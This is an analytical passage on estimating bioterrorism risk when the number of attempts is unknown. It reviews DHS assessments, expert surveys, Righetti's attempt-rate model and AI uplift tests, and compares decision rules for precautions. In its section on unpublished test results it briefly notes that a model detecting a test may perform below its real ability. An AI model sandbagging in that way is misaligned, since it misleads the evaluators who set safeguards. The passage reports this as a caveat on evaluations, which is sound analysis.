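The department continued its risk assessments. A second directive, in 2007, had ordered it to combine chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in a single assessment and update it at least every two years. Between 2004 and early 2012, the department spent at least $70 million on more than 20 risk assessments in these fields, according to *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

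Its auditors wanted to know whether anyone used the results. They identified 12 plans for responding to such attacks, two of which were directly informed by the assessments. Officials said the assessments had provided background for another seven, but could not document how. The assessments were not used for the other three, and the officials responsible for two of those did not know the assessments existed.

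The auditors also looked at seven programmes for detecting or responding to attacks. The assessments had directly informed only one, a network of air monitors called BioWatch. Officials there used them to check a decision that had already been made, confirming that the equipment could generally detect the highest-ranked agents. The committee had feared that a faulty model would misdirect the government's spending, but the model seems to have had little influence on it.

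GAO recommended written rules on when to consult the assessments, and the department agreed. In April 2016 officials said they had put the rules on indefinite hold while they worked on a new set of tools. They had found 102 departmental programmes with some ability to affect the national risk, and hoped to estimate how much risk each could "buy down". This was closer to what the committee had asked for in 2008, since it compared possible actions instead of ranking dangers. It was also more demanding, because an analyst needs to know how much risk there was to say how much a programme removes, and that requires the base rate that the earlier ranking had avoided.

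The assessment continued under its old name for some time and was still in the list of abbreviations in GAO's October 2017 report, *Biothreat Awareness*. A government web page archived in December 2020, *Department of Homeland Security (DHS)*, described the department as the lead agency for the threat and risk assessments that help set requirements for medical countermeasures. These later versions remained internal government tools. Better methods may have made them more accurate, but outsiders still had no figure for the number of attempts.

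### Asking the experts directly

Surveys are cheaper than 17-stage models, and their results are public. Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, published the most quoted one in June 2005. He asked specialists in security and weapons proliferation how likely various attacks were within five and ten years, and 85 answered. The survey is often cited as putting the chance of an attack within ten years at 70%.

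Lugar got that figure by combining the answers about nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological attacks. It covered attacks anywhere in the world, whether or not the attacker was a terrorist. For a biological attack alone, the average estimate was about a one-in-three chance over ten years.

By the summer of 2015, no major biological attack was known to have occurred. The combined forecast had come true through a chemical attack in August 2013, when the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Western governments blamed the Syrian army. Someone who remembers only the 70% could therefore wrongly credit the experts with predicting a biological attack.

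Ten years without an attack are only weak evidence against the biological forecast. The probability of seeing no attack was 67% if the true chance of one over that period was one in three, and 99% if the true chance was 1%. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 in favour of the lower figure.

In 2015 Crystal Boddie and three colleagues published another survey, *Assessing the bioweapons threat*, in the journal *Science*. They used the *Delphi method*, in which specialists answer separately, see a summary of the others' answers, and can then revise their own. The method is meant to let people learn from each other without deferring to whoever is most senior or talks the most. On average, the participants put the chance of a large-scale biological attack within ten years at a little under 60%.

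Individual answers ranged from close to zero to near certainty, so the average doesn't represent a shared view. If half of a group says 20% and the other half says 95%, the average is about 58%, which nobody in the group believes. Such a wide spread among people who work on the same subject suggests that they relied on different assumptions about hidden attempts rather than on a common body of evidence.

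The second ten years have also ended without a known attack on that scale. That absence favours a 1% forecast over the survey's average by a little more than two to one, and the two decades together favour the low forecasts by between three and four to one. This is enough to raise doubts about the averages, but not to persuade someone who was already confident in them. Nor does it show that 1% is correct, since a forecast of 5% would have done almost as well.

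### Forecasts that nobody can score

A forecaster's record normally shows how far to trust the next forecast. Weather forecasters learn every day whether the event they forecast happened, and they are often graded by the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not.

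Secrecy can reverse these grades. Suppose one expert gives a 90% chance of at least one biological attempt by terrorists within five years, and another gives 10%. Police stop an attempt and keep it secret. The public record shows no attempt, so the first expert scores 0.81 and the second 0.01. Someone with access to the files would swap the two scores. After several such cases, the forecasters with the best public reputations could be the ones who best predict what governments announce.

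Asking only about large attacks, which are hard to hide, avoids most of this problem, but the answers would be a poor guide to the number of attempts. Questions about arrests or indictments can be settled sooner, but the answers depend on police work and publicity as well as terrorism. The best solution would be to have forecasters submit sealed estimates of the number of foiled plots and have an official with a security clearance score them against the classified files. The official could publish the scores without describing any of the cases.

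People who can read the files might give better answers than outsiders, and comparing the two groups' forecasts would help test this. The DHS assessment is only indirect evidence, because its numbers are classified. Intelligence analysts supplied many of its probabilities, and DHS described the information behind them as real but incomplete. The analysts evidently had enough information to form an opinion about what terrorists prefer, but nothing in the dispute with the National Research Council suggests that they had a count of attempts from which to calculate the first branch.

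Even a clear difference between the two groups would be hard to interpret. If cleared experts gave higher probabilities, they might have seen evidence of hidden plots, or careers spent looking for such plots might have made them more worried. A survey could partly separate these explanations by asking people before and after they gain access, or by including cleared staff who work on unrelated subjects. Brown and Cox are pessimistic about both kinds of expert. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasts as showing that experts do slightly worse than random guessing when they predict what other countries, fighters and leaders will do. That is a reason to be wary of confident answers, but Tetlock's experts were forecasting politics in general, and few of their questions resembled this one.

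### The British register

The British government publishes absolute estimates of risk while keeping its full assessment classified. Its *National Risk Register* is the public version of that assessment, the National Security Risk Assessment. For each danger, officials describe a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, meaning a bad but plausible version of the event, and estimate its likelihood and impact. The results appear on a grid, so readers can compare an attack with a flood or a pandemic.

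The 2023 edition of the register groups deliberate biological attacks with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones, and divides the group by scale. The register shows that the government takes large attacks of this sort seriously, but not how much of the danger is biological.

The likelihoods are given in broad bands. The second lowest runs from 0.2% to 1%, which for malicious acts is the chance over two years, so an event in that band would happen on average once every 200 to 1,000 years. People can still dispute an estimate this broad, and it would change if officials came to believe that the danger had grown tenfold, whereas the shares in the American ranking would not.

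Officials estimate these likelihoods by judging whether anyone intends to carry out the attack and is able to, and how vulnerable the target is. The public version leaves out the evidence for those judgements. The likelihoods already allow for police and intelligence work to prevent an attack, so the quieter and busier imaginary worlds could both fall in the same likelihood band.

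## Measuring AI's effect on a risk with no known baseline

The lack of a known number of attempts matters most when something may be making attempts more likely to succeed. AI companies test whether their models could help an amateur build a biological weapon, and these tests give some idea of how much a model improves one person's chances. But the added risk also depends on how many people try.

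Suppose a trial finds that a model raises the success rate of science graduates from 1% to 11%. If one graduate attempts an attack every ten years, the model adds one successful attack per century. If ten attempt one every year, the model adds one a year. The trial's result would be the same in both cases, and a larger trial would not show which case is true.

### Why cyberattacks are easier to measure

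The safety policies of AI companies set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a company promises extra safeguards. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to replace the companies' differing thresholds with common ones. For deliberate misuse they started from expected harm:

expected harm per year = *N* × *P* × *H*

Here *N* is the number of attempted attacks per year, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *H* is the harm a successful attack causes.

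For cyberattacks, all three have some connection to observed events. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate the worldwide damage at about $500 billion a year, partly from surveys of businesses and individuals, which also pick up unreported attacks. Researchers can also estimate *P* by having a model attack a simulated company network. Two models released in April 2026 were the first to complete one standard 32-step attack, one in two of its ten tries and the other in six of ten.

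Anterola and colleagues found nothing comparable for biological weapons. They describe *N* as effectively zero and *H* as hypothetical, and note that nobody has observed *P* for a complete attack. Analysts can correct a wrong estimate about cyberattacks when new data arrive, but a biological model "cannot be back-tested against outcomes that do not exist". They therefore proposed a working threshold for cyberattacks, but for biology they only described the evidence a threshold would need.

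The claim that *N* is effectively zero goes too far. The number of sophisticated attacks that succeeded is close to zero, but *N* counts attempts, and the Maryland data contain 130 of those. The cyber figures are also rough, since the 90% interval around the $500 billion estimate runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. But researchers can survey fraud victims, which they can't do for a foiled or abandoned biological plot because it has no victims.

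### A model with six numbers

Righetti tried to get from test results to a yearly risk anyway. The model covers one danger, a person or very small group starting an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. It multiplies six numbers:

- the people with enough education and money to try
- the share of them with the technical ability to succeed
- the share of those whom practical obstacles, including the police, would not stop
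- the share who would put at least a month of effort into an attempt in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the deaths such an epidemic would cause.

The table shows the central estimates for the first four, without further help from AI. The last column multiplies them together.

| Group | People worldwide | Technically able | Not stopped | Attempts per million people per year | Attacks per year |
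|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with a PhD | 150,000 | 20% | 65% | 0.3 | 0.0059 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 26% | 0.03 | 0.0016 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.05% | 26% | 0.01 | 0.0003 |

These add up to about one attack every 130 years. Righetti gives an attack a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.15%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 1.4%. An epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average, and the median result of the simulations is about 2,000 expected deaths a year.

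About three quarters of that risk comes from the biologists, although they are by far the smallest group. At 0.3 attempts per million, one of them would try roughly every 22 years. There is very little public evidence to check this estimate against. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters was a government microbiologist, but his is a single disputed case, and anthrax does not cause epidemics.

The model also implies many failures. If people who lack the ability try as often as those who have it, there are two or three attempts a year worldwide, nearly all with no chance of success. Righetti also assumes that plotters give up quickly. Of those who put in a month, about 32% are still trying after three months and 8% after a year. Most attempts would then end before anyone had a reason to notice them, so their low visibility largely follows from the model's assumptions.

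### Where the attempt rate comes from

Righetti had good data on how many people have science degrees and how deadly natural epidemics have been, but very little on how many people would attempt a biological attack. Righetti therefore estimated the attempt rate for graduates from several *reference classes*, which are better-recorded events that might happen about as often.

The most direct evidence is the Maryland data, which contain 48 biological cases involving individuals. Righetti removed those involving toxins such as ricin, which left 13. About half of the people whose education is known had a degree, which suggests that graduates account for six or seven of the 13 cases. Among 21 million graduates over 30 years, that is about 0.01 cases per million graduates per year. Some of these people would never have wanted an epidemic, which makes the figure too high, but the database also misses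 attempts, which makes it too low. Righetti guessed that the two errors roughly cancel.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher who helped with the model, reviewed the organisations that had pursued CBRN weapons and judged which would have wanted to cause an epidemic if they could. She counted about 2.5 cases between 1970 and 2024, with Aum Shinrikyo the only strong one. That gives a rate of roughly 0.002 per million.

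Another class is plots to kill American presidents, which are also rare, difficult and likely to ruin the plotter's life. Wikipedia lists 32 since the Second World War. The country had an average of 175 million adults over that period, so the rate is one plot a year for every 400 million adults, or 0.0025 per million. The appendix uses this figure. The main text mistakenly divides the 32 plots by 400 million and gets about 0.1 per million, which is at least thirty times too high.

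Righetti also estimated how many people hold beliefs that might justify an epidemic, such as hatred of humanity or a wish for the world to end. This estimate is based on comparing the sizes of online forums, where many people post things they don't mean. Applying the rates at which jihadists, far-right extremists and environmental activists act on their beliefs gives a median of one attempt every ten years in the United States, or 0.0005 per million adults per year. Righetti treats this as a lower bound because it covers only three ideologies and leaves out attackers who have none.

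Williams and colleagues surveyed 46 specialists and 22 "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The median estimates were 0.1 attempts per million graduates and 10 per million biologists with PhDs. Two answers implied that one person in a thousand would try each year. Righetti suspected that some participants had misread the question, and treated the survey's estimates as an upper bound.

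| Basis for the estimate | Attempts per million per year |
|---|---|
| Extreme beliefs | 0.0005 |
| Hadshar's cases | 0.002 |
| Plots against presidents, as in the appendix | 0.0025 |
| Recorded biological cases | 0.01 |
| Survey, for graduates | 0.1 |
| Righetti's conclusion in the appendix | 0.001 |
| Rate for graduates in the model | 0.03 |

The estimates differ by a factor of 200. The model's rate is also thirty times the appendix's final rate. The mistake about presidents may partly explain this, since 0.03 is roughly the geometric mean of 0.01 and the mistaken 0.1.

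A comparison with mass shootings also suggests that 0.03 is high. The United States has about one mass shooting a year for every 12 million adults, and Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism is probably more than ten times rarer, which would put it below 0.008 per million. The rate could still be higher, because the public hears of nearly every mass shooting but not of every biological attempt. 0.03 is a defensible guess if it allows for hidden attempts, but the recorded cases alone do not support it.

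### What happens when AI helps

In the main scenario, a trial finds that AI raises the share of graduates with the technical ability from 1% to 11%, and a second test finds that AI also helps them plan. The number of people able to carry out an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, with a 90% interval from 0.15% to nearly 13%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The risk grows proportionally less than the number of capable people because most of those who gain the ability are graduates, who are less likely than the biologists to attempt an attack.

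Nearly half of the increase comes from an assumption rather than from the tests. Righetti assumes that graduates and less educated people would try twice as often if they knew that AI had improved their chances. Without that assumption, the central values give a risk of about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. An increase in attempts is plausible, and Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, also judge that AI help with planning will probably raise both the number of terrorist attempts and their success rate. But they claim to know only the direction of the change, and nobody has the data to derive a doubling.

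Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own numbers. Their median estimate was that the risk would rise from 0.1% a year (interval 0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (interval 0.1% to 3.3%). This is close to Righetti's result, but the reviewers had read a draft with the author's estimates before giving theirs, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently. Individual estimates also differed widely, and some reviewers' ranges did not overlap.

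### If attempts are thirty times as frequent

Some of Righetti's specialists suspected a thirtyfold gap for ricin. Nobody knows whether it also holds for epidemics, but the survey is a second reason to try a factor of thirty, because its median for biologists with PhDs is 33 times the rate in the model. Using the survey's medians in the model raises the baseline risk to about 4% a year.

If attempts were thirty times as frequent, the baseline would be 4.5% a year instead of 0.15%. The probability of 25 years without such an epidemic would then be 0.955^25, or 32%, compared with 96% at the lower rate. Those 25 years are therefore only three times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of about 25%.

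The next table applies the same sevenfold effect of AI to three possible rates of attempts. The first row uses a rate thirty times lower, as in the appendix.

| Attempts compared with the model | Epidemics per year, before | Epidemics per year, with AI help | Added deaths per year | Chance of 25 quiet years, before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thirtieth | 0.00005 | 0.00035 | 400 | 99.9% |
| Same | 0.0015 | 0.0105 | 12,000 | 96% |
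| Thirty times | 0.045 | 0.315 | 360,000 | 32% |

With identical test results, the added harm ranges from a few hundred deaths a year to several hundred thousand. In the bottom row, an epidemic occurs nearly every three years, so the increase would soon become obvious. The increase in the middle row would be harder to notice, because ten years without an epidemic would have a probability of 90% if AI had raised the risk to 1.05% a year and 98.5% if it had changed nothing. A decade without an attack would therefore hardly help anyone decide whether the model's estimate of AI's effect was right.

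All these figures assume a constant yearly chance, but the chance has probably changed. Biology has become easier since 2001, and terrorism comes in waves. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s. The quiet record favours a constant 0.15% chance of an epidemic by only 1.25 to one over a chance that was 0.15% for twenty years and 4.5% for the last five. The calculation also assumes that somebody would have recognised a deliberate epidemic as deliberate.

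A factor of thirty may be too large, because the model's rate for graduates is already three times the recorded rate. At ten times the model's rate, the baseline would be 1.5% a year. There would then be a 69% chance of 25 quiet years, so the record provides very little evidence against a baseline that high.

### The practitioners' case

The laboratory specialists Olvera interviewed would start instead from how hard the weapons are to make and how poorly they suit most attackers' aims. Nobody can control when or where a disease spreads, and a group that vaccinates its own people before an attack gives itself away.

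If biological attacks are as difficult as some argue, hidden attempts matter less for the risk today. Suppose attempts are thirty times as common as the model assumes, but only one in a hundred of the people it counts as capable could carry out an attack. The risk would then be 30% of the original estimate, because most of the extra attempts would fail.

Specialists disagree about the difficulty nearly as much as about the attempts. Olvera asked two of them how many Americans could misuse the genome of a virus. Matt Sharkey of RAND, a research organisation, estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and more if industry is included. Michael Montague, a biologist, put the number at 40 to 70. Righetti's estimate of 22,000 capable biologists worldwide corresponds to about 6,000 in the United States, which matches the low end of Sharkey's range but is about a hundred times too high if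 Montague is right.

AI might also reduce the difficulty, and Olvera accepts that automated laboratories could lower the skill needed. The risk would then rise most if many people had already been trying and failing, as in the imaginary world with more attempts. So even if practitioners are right that hidden attempts hardly matter now, the harm a more helpful model does could still depend on how many there are.

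Their argument about motives is stronger. Olvera points out that AI also helps people plan bombings and cyberattacks, so a terrorist with a practical aim may have no more reason than before to choose a disease. The exceptions are people who want to kill indiscriminately, who have no obvious reason to mind that a disease can't be controlled. Almost all the experts Righetti interviewed thought this motive exceptionally rare, though several could imagine an attempt once in a generation. Although low, that rate is about the same as the one used in the model for biologists with PhDs. It could also rise if new kinds of attackers emerge, which Olvera accepts is possible.

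### What AI companies have detected

AI companies can see some activity that the police cannot, because people who want a model's help have to ask for it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases of biological misuse that the company, which makes the Claude models, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company believed that no other private firm had published evidence of this kind.

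None of the five cases is known to be biological terrorism. The people involved were working scientists, several with links to state institutions. Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm, but it worried that their research could also serve a weapons programme. In at least two cases, Anthropic said it banned the accounts because the users were in countries where it does not offer its service. It withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents, so outsiders cannot judge how worrying the work was.

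Some of the coverage dropped these qualifications. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons". Fox Business's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* was more careful, describing research that could aid such development. A researcher compiling a list of attempts from headlines could add five cases from the first article and none from the second.

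Anthropic also gave a rough idea of how common such cases are. It searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This makes the five cases, which the company picked as notable examples, easier to interpret. But the search covered state institutions, so it provides almost no evidence about people acting alone.

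A blocked request is not an attempt, and it is even weaker evidence than a banned account, because it may come from a student, a novelist or somebody testing the filter. Suppose that ten million people ask a model about biology in a month and ten of them are planning an attack. If the filter stops nine of the ten and wrongly stops one in a thousand of the others, it will block about 10,000 people, and fewer than one in a thousand of them will be a plotter. (These numbers are invented, and ten plotters is probably far too many.)

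Counts of blocked requests also depend on how strictly a company filters them. Anthropic gave its recent models stronger safeguards that restrict a much wider range of biological questions. Blocked requests could rise sharply after such a change even if users' intentions stayed the same, just as reports of stray radioactive material rose when countries installed more detectors.

Adding up several companies' figures would create further errors. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), people who misuse AI seldom use only one platform and may use different models at different stages. Three companies could therefore count the same plotter, and all of them would miss somebody who runs a downloaded model at home or never uses AI. To count attempts from these records, someone would have to match cases between companies and find out what the users did next. The companies can't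 find that out alone. Anthropic passes some of its findings to the authorities, but what happens after that is usually secret.

Governments have published more about what AI can do than about who has misused it. More than 30 countries support the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition lists biological weapons among its increasing and emerging concerns, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. The report reviews scientific research on AI's abilities and risks. That research can help estimate *P* but not *N*.

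### Test results that outsiders cannot check

Even the evidence about AI models' abilities is incomplete. When Anterola and colleagues compared seven models' results on biological tests, they had to enter "not reported" on one of the main tests for GPT-5.5 and on two for Mythos Preview. Both models were released in April 2026. They also list a group of OpenAI tests whose methods are unpublished. Companies have good reason to keep dangerous questions and answers secret, but a score is much less informative without them.

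The published scores are hard to interpret. In Anthropic's trials, people using one model scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and the figure for a later model was 1.97. The company had set a warning level of 2 in advance. The next model seemed slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues point out that the samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the differences may be due to chance. A model that detects that it is being tested may also perform below its real ability.

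Righetti's estimate of a 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic also rests on evidence that was withheld. It relies heavily on private conversations with experts, and the report omits much of the reasoning because it is sensitive, though some decision-makers can ask for more. Readers can't check why Righetti chose 20%, although they can put a different number into the model.

Companies have mostly dealt with the uncertainty by assuming the worse case. In May 2025, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Later that year, OpenAI put GPT-5 in its "High" category while stating that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model belonged there. Both companies added safeguards as a result, which is reasonable if underestimating a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, but these decisions don't measure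 how much the models help or how many people are trying to make such weapons.

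## Choosing precautions when the base rate is hidden

Governments, like AI companies, have to choose precautions without knowing how many attacks to expect. They can use several rules to do so, which sometimes lead to different choices.

### Expected loss

The standard rule is to buy a precaution if it lowers the expected loss by more than it costs. When the probability of an attack is itself uncertain, the calculation uses its average value.

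Suppose analysts think the yearly chance of an attack costing $1 trillion is equally likely to be 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. The average is about 0.28%, which gives an expected loss of $2.8 billion a year. The highest value accounts for 90% of that loss. Doubling it would nearly double the expected loss, while cutting the lowest value to zero would change the expected loss by less than 0.1%. An official who used the middle of the range, about 0.03%, would budget for a loss of only $300 million a year. If Righetti's interval of 0.02% to 1.4% describes a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its average is also well above the central estimate, at about 0.4% compared with 0.15%.

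The size of attacks can matter in the same way. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) used a power law in which chemical and biological attacks become about three times rarer with each tenfold rise in deaths. Each tenfold band then adds about three times as many expected deaths as the band below it, so the largest attacks account for most of the total. But in the curve that Clauset and colleagues fitted to terrorist attacks of all kinds, attacks become 24 times rarer with each tenfold rise, and each band adds less than half as many expected deaths as the one below. Too few biological attacks are on record to show which pattern they follow.

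Expected loss therefore depends most on the numbers with the least evidence behind them. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated what it would cost to reduce the risk of human extinction from biological weapons by bringing the world's health systems up to international standards. Counting future generations, they got between 12 cents and $1,600 per year of life saved. When they discounted future lives at 5% a year, the range was $1,300 to $16 million. Rich countries usually consider anything under $100,000 a reasonable price, and the same programme could cost far less or far more than that.

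### How likely an attack must be

Break-even analysis starts from the price of a measure and works out how likely an attack would have to be to justify it:

break-even probability = yearly cost / (loss from an attack × share of the risk removed)

If an attack would cost $100 billion, a measure that costs $1 billion a year and removes 20% of the risk breaks even when the annual probability of an attack is 5%. If an attack would cost $10 trillion, the break-even probability is 0.05%. People who disagree about the probability can still agree on the decision if all their estimates are on the same side of the break-even probability.

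Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, applied the method to annual American spending on domestic counterterrorism, which they estimated had risen by $75 billion since 2001. Assuming the extra money halved the risk, it would pay for itself only if, without any defences, there would be 300 attacks a year like the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, or three like September 11 every four years. They found that implausible. The FBI's $3 billion counterterrorism budget was easier to justify. Assuming it removed 90% of the risk, it would be worth the money if the threat were one attack on the scale of September 11 every sixty years.

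The method still requires guessing the loss from an attack and the share of the risk that the measure removes. Mueller and Stewart call their 90% estimate for the FBI generous, and at 50% the required number of attacks would nearly double. The assumed loss can matter much more. Changing it in the $1 billion example moved the threshold a hundredfold, so someone who wants a particular answer can often get it by choosing a suitable attack.

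The case for vaccinating against smallpox before an attack depends on how likely the attack is and how many people it would kill. *A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy* (Bozzette, Boer and colleagues, 2003) estimated that vaccinating American health workers in advance would cause 25 deaths. In a scenario with about 300 deaths, vaccination would prevent more deaths than it caused only if the chance of the attack exceeded 22%. In one with about 55,000 deaths, the threshold was 0.2%.

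The US government had already announced a vaccination programme in December 2002. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program*, the president said there was no information that an attack was imminent, and the chair of the official vaccine committee had heard only that the risk was "low but not zero". That could mean 0.1% or 10%, and the lower threshold lies between them.

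The government planned to offer the smallpox vaccine to 500,000 people at first and later to as many as 10 million, but fewer than 40,000 had taken it by the end of 2004. The head of one large hospital system worried that officials had evidence they were not sharing. A university hospital decided to vaccinate only if a case appeared anywhere in the world, the government reported a serious risk, or somebody found the virus outside the two approved repositories. This was a sensible way to decide without knowing the probability of an attack, although the warning might have come too late.

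### When the estimate itself may be wrong

A measure can also fail the break-even test because somebody has calculated that an attack is extremely unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is only the probability of a catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe, if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe, if flawed) × P(flawed)

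Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a million. There is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and if it is, the risk is 1%. The possible flaw contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or ten in a million, which is nearly all of the total risk of about eleven in a million.

One in 1,000 is a modest allowance for error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. In a sample from two leading journals, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Estimates of biological terrorism have contained more serious errors, including the repeated-attack formula that gave 1.25 instead of 10.

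Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw in an ordinary estimate could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower, but a figure of one in a million can rise much further than it can fall. For the same reason, the correction hardly matters for larger probabilities. With the same allowance for error, Righetti's 0.15% would rise by less than 1% of its value, while the lowest of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's extinction estimates, 1.6 in 100 million a year, would rise more than 600-fold.

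That increase depends entirely on the 1% probability assumed if the argument is flawed, and there is seldom evidence for such a number. If the assumed probability were one in 10,000, the lowest estimate would rise only about sevenfold. The possibility of error is a good reason to distrust a tiny probability, but this method is a poor way to calculate a replacement. Ord and colleagues recommend finding a second, independent argument, because both would have to fail to undermine the estimate. This is difficult for biological terrorism, where different models often rely on the opinions of the same few specialists.

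### Measures that pay at any plausible rate

Brown and Cox recommended making robust choices to defend against adaptive attackers. This approach also helps when nobody knows how many attackers there are, because it favours measures that do reasonably well across the whole range of plausible rates.

This example uses invented figures to compare two measures that each cost $1 billion a year, when an attack would cost $1 trillion. A specialised defence removes 30% of the risk from attacks and has no other benefit. Better disease surveillance removes only 10%, but it also prevents $1.2 billion a year in losses from natural outbreaks. The table gives each measure's yearly benefit minus its cost.

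| Yearly chance of an attack | Specialised defence | Disease surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −$0.97 billion | +$0.21 billion |
| 0.1% | −$0.70 billion | +$0.30 billion |
| 1% | +$2.00 billion | +$1.20 billion |

Surveillance is worth its cost in every row. The specialised defence is the better purchase only if the annual chance of an attack is above 0.6%, and it loses money if that chance is below about 0.33%.

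The United States faced a similar choice over BioWatch, its network of air monitors. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *BioWatch and Public Health Surveillance* (2011) put the cost at $80 million a year, or $200 million with a planned upgrade. The monitors had produced dozens of alerts, none of which turned out to involve terrorism or human illness. The reviewers thought monitors and ordinary disease surveillance complemented each other, but noted that surveillance covers more diseases and that health departments use it every day.

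The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *BioWatch and Enhanced National Biosurveillance Resources* (2011) could not determine whether BioWatch was worth its price. The committee did not receive the official estimates of how likely an attack was, though it considered such judgements crucial to the decision. It also lacked the data to measure the overall costs and effectiveness of disease surveillance. The case for surveillance as a robust choice therefore rests partly on the assumption that it works well against natural disease.

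That assumption is easier to test than one about attacks, because natural outbreaks happen often. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a World Bank estimate that bringing health systems up to minimal standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year and prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. A 2022 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point recommended preparing for outbreaks in general, since hospitals would respond to a contagious disease in much the same way whether or not terrorists had caused it. But surveillance detects an outbreak only after people fall ill, so it cannot replace the police work that stops an attack.

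### Precaution and its costs

Some people would go further and act against a possible catastrophe even if its probability is very low or unknown. The main objection is that this principle could prohibit almost anything, provided someone claimed that the disaster would be big enough. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper about the risks of AI, replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The same reply works for biological attacks if the chance is around 0.1% a year. It is much weaker for extinction risks of one in 100 million, where a speculative number of future lives can justify any precaution.

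Precautions against bioterrorism also divert money and staff from known dangers. Leitenberg notes that infections caught in American hospitals kill about 99,000 people a year and influenza about 36,000. *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (Bain and Cirincione, 2006) quotes his complaint that the government was using most of its resources "to prepare for the wrong contingency", when a flu pandemic was more likely.

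The smallpox programme had this effect on a small scale. In a March 2003 survey cited by the Institute of Medicine, 79% of local health agencies said it had harmed their other preparations for biological terrorism. Some delayed childhood immunisations, and one county struggled to handle a tuberculosis outbreak while its staff worked on smallpox.

Break-even analysis is a fairer guide to spending the next billion dollars than a comparison of death tolls, because a common disease may already receive so much money that more would help little. Mueller and Stewart report that American analysts often value a life at $6 million to $7 million. At $7 million, the $57 billion that the United States had authorised for biological defence by early 2009 would need to save about 8,000 lives to break even. Biological terrorism has killed far fewer people than that, but Righetti's average epidemic would kill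 2.5 million, so the spending could be justified even if it had only a small chance of preventing one such epidemic.

### What the secret count is worth

Information is valuable to a decision-maker only if it could change the decision. A count of foiled plots could do that for, say, an interception programme that would cost $1 billion a year and raise the interception rate from 80% to 90%. In the busier of the two imaginary worlds, the programme would prevent 0.005 successful attacks a year, which is worth $5 billion a year if an attack costs $1 trillion. In the quieter world, it would prevent none and be worth nothing.

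A government that thinks the two worlds equally likely should keep the programme, because the expected benefit is $2.5 billion. If it then learned that it was in the quieter world, it could end the programme and save $1 billion a year. There is a 50% chance of that, so the count is worth $500 million a year on average. The value changes with the government's initial beliefs:

| Initial probability of the busier world | Decision without the count | Average yearly value of the count |
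|---|---|---|
| 1% | End the programme | $40 million |
| 20% | Either | $800 million |
| 50% | Keep the programme | $500 million |
| 99% | Keep the programme | $10 million |

The count is worth most when the two options look equally good, and very little when the government is already nearly certain which is better. If an attack cost only $100 billion, the count would be worth nothing. The programme would then prevent just $500 million in losses a year even in the busier world, so the government should end it either way. The count also wouldn't affect a choice about disease surveillance that is worth its cost at any plausible rate.

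An imperfect count of foiled plots can still be useful. If auditors identified the right world 90% of the time, their report would be worth $250 million a year to a government that initially thought the two worlds equally likely. Foiled plots average 4.5 a year in the busier world and zero in the quieter one, so the auditors would only need to report whether there had been more than ten in the past decade. A government could publish that without giving the exact number.

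Agencies that hold the files may already know the count. If so, publishing it would mainly help people who make decisions without it, such as legislators who vote on budgets, the hospital managers who had to decide about smallpox vaccine, and the committee that reviewed BioWatch.

A count of foiled plots would not show how many would have succeeded or how many people they would have killed, though the example assumes both are known. Millett and Snyder-Beattie recommend funding research on the most extreme risks before committing large sums. A count of mostly amateurish plots would contribute little to that research.

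### When prevention works

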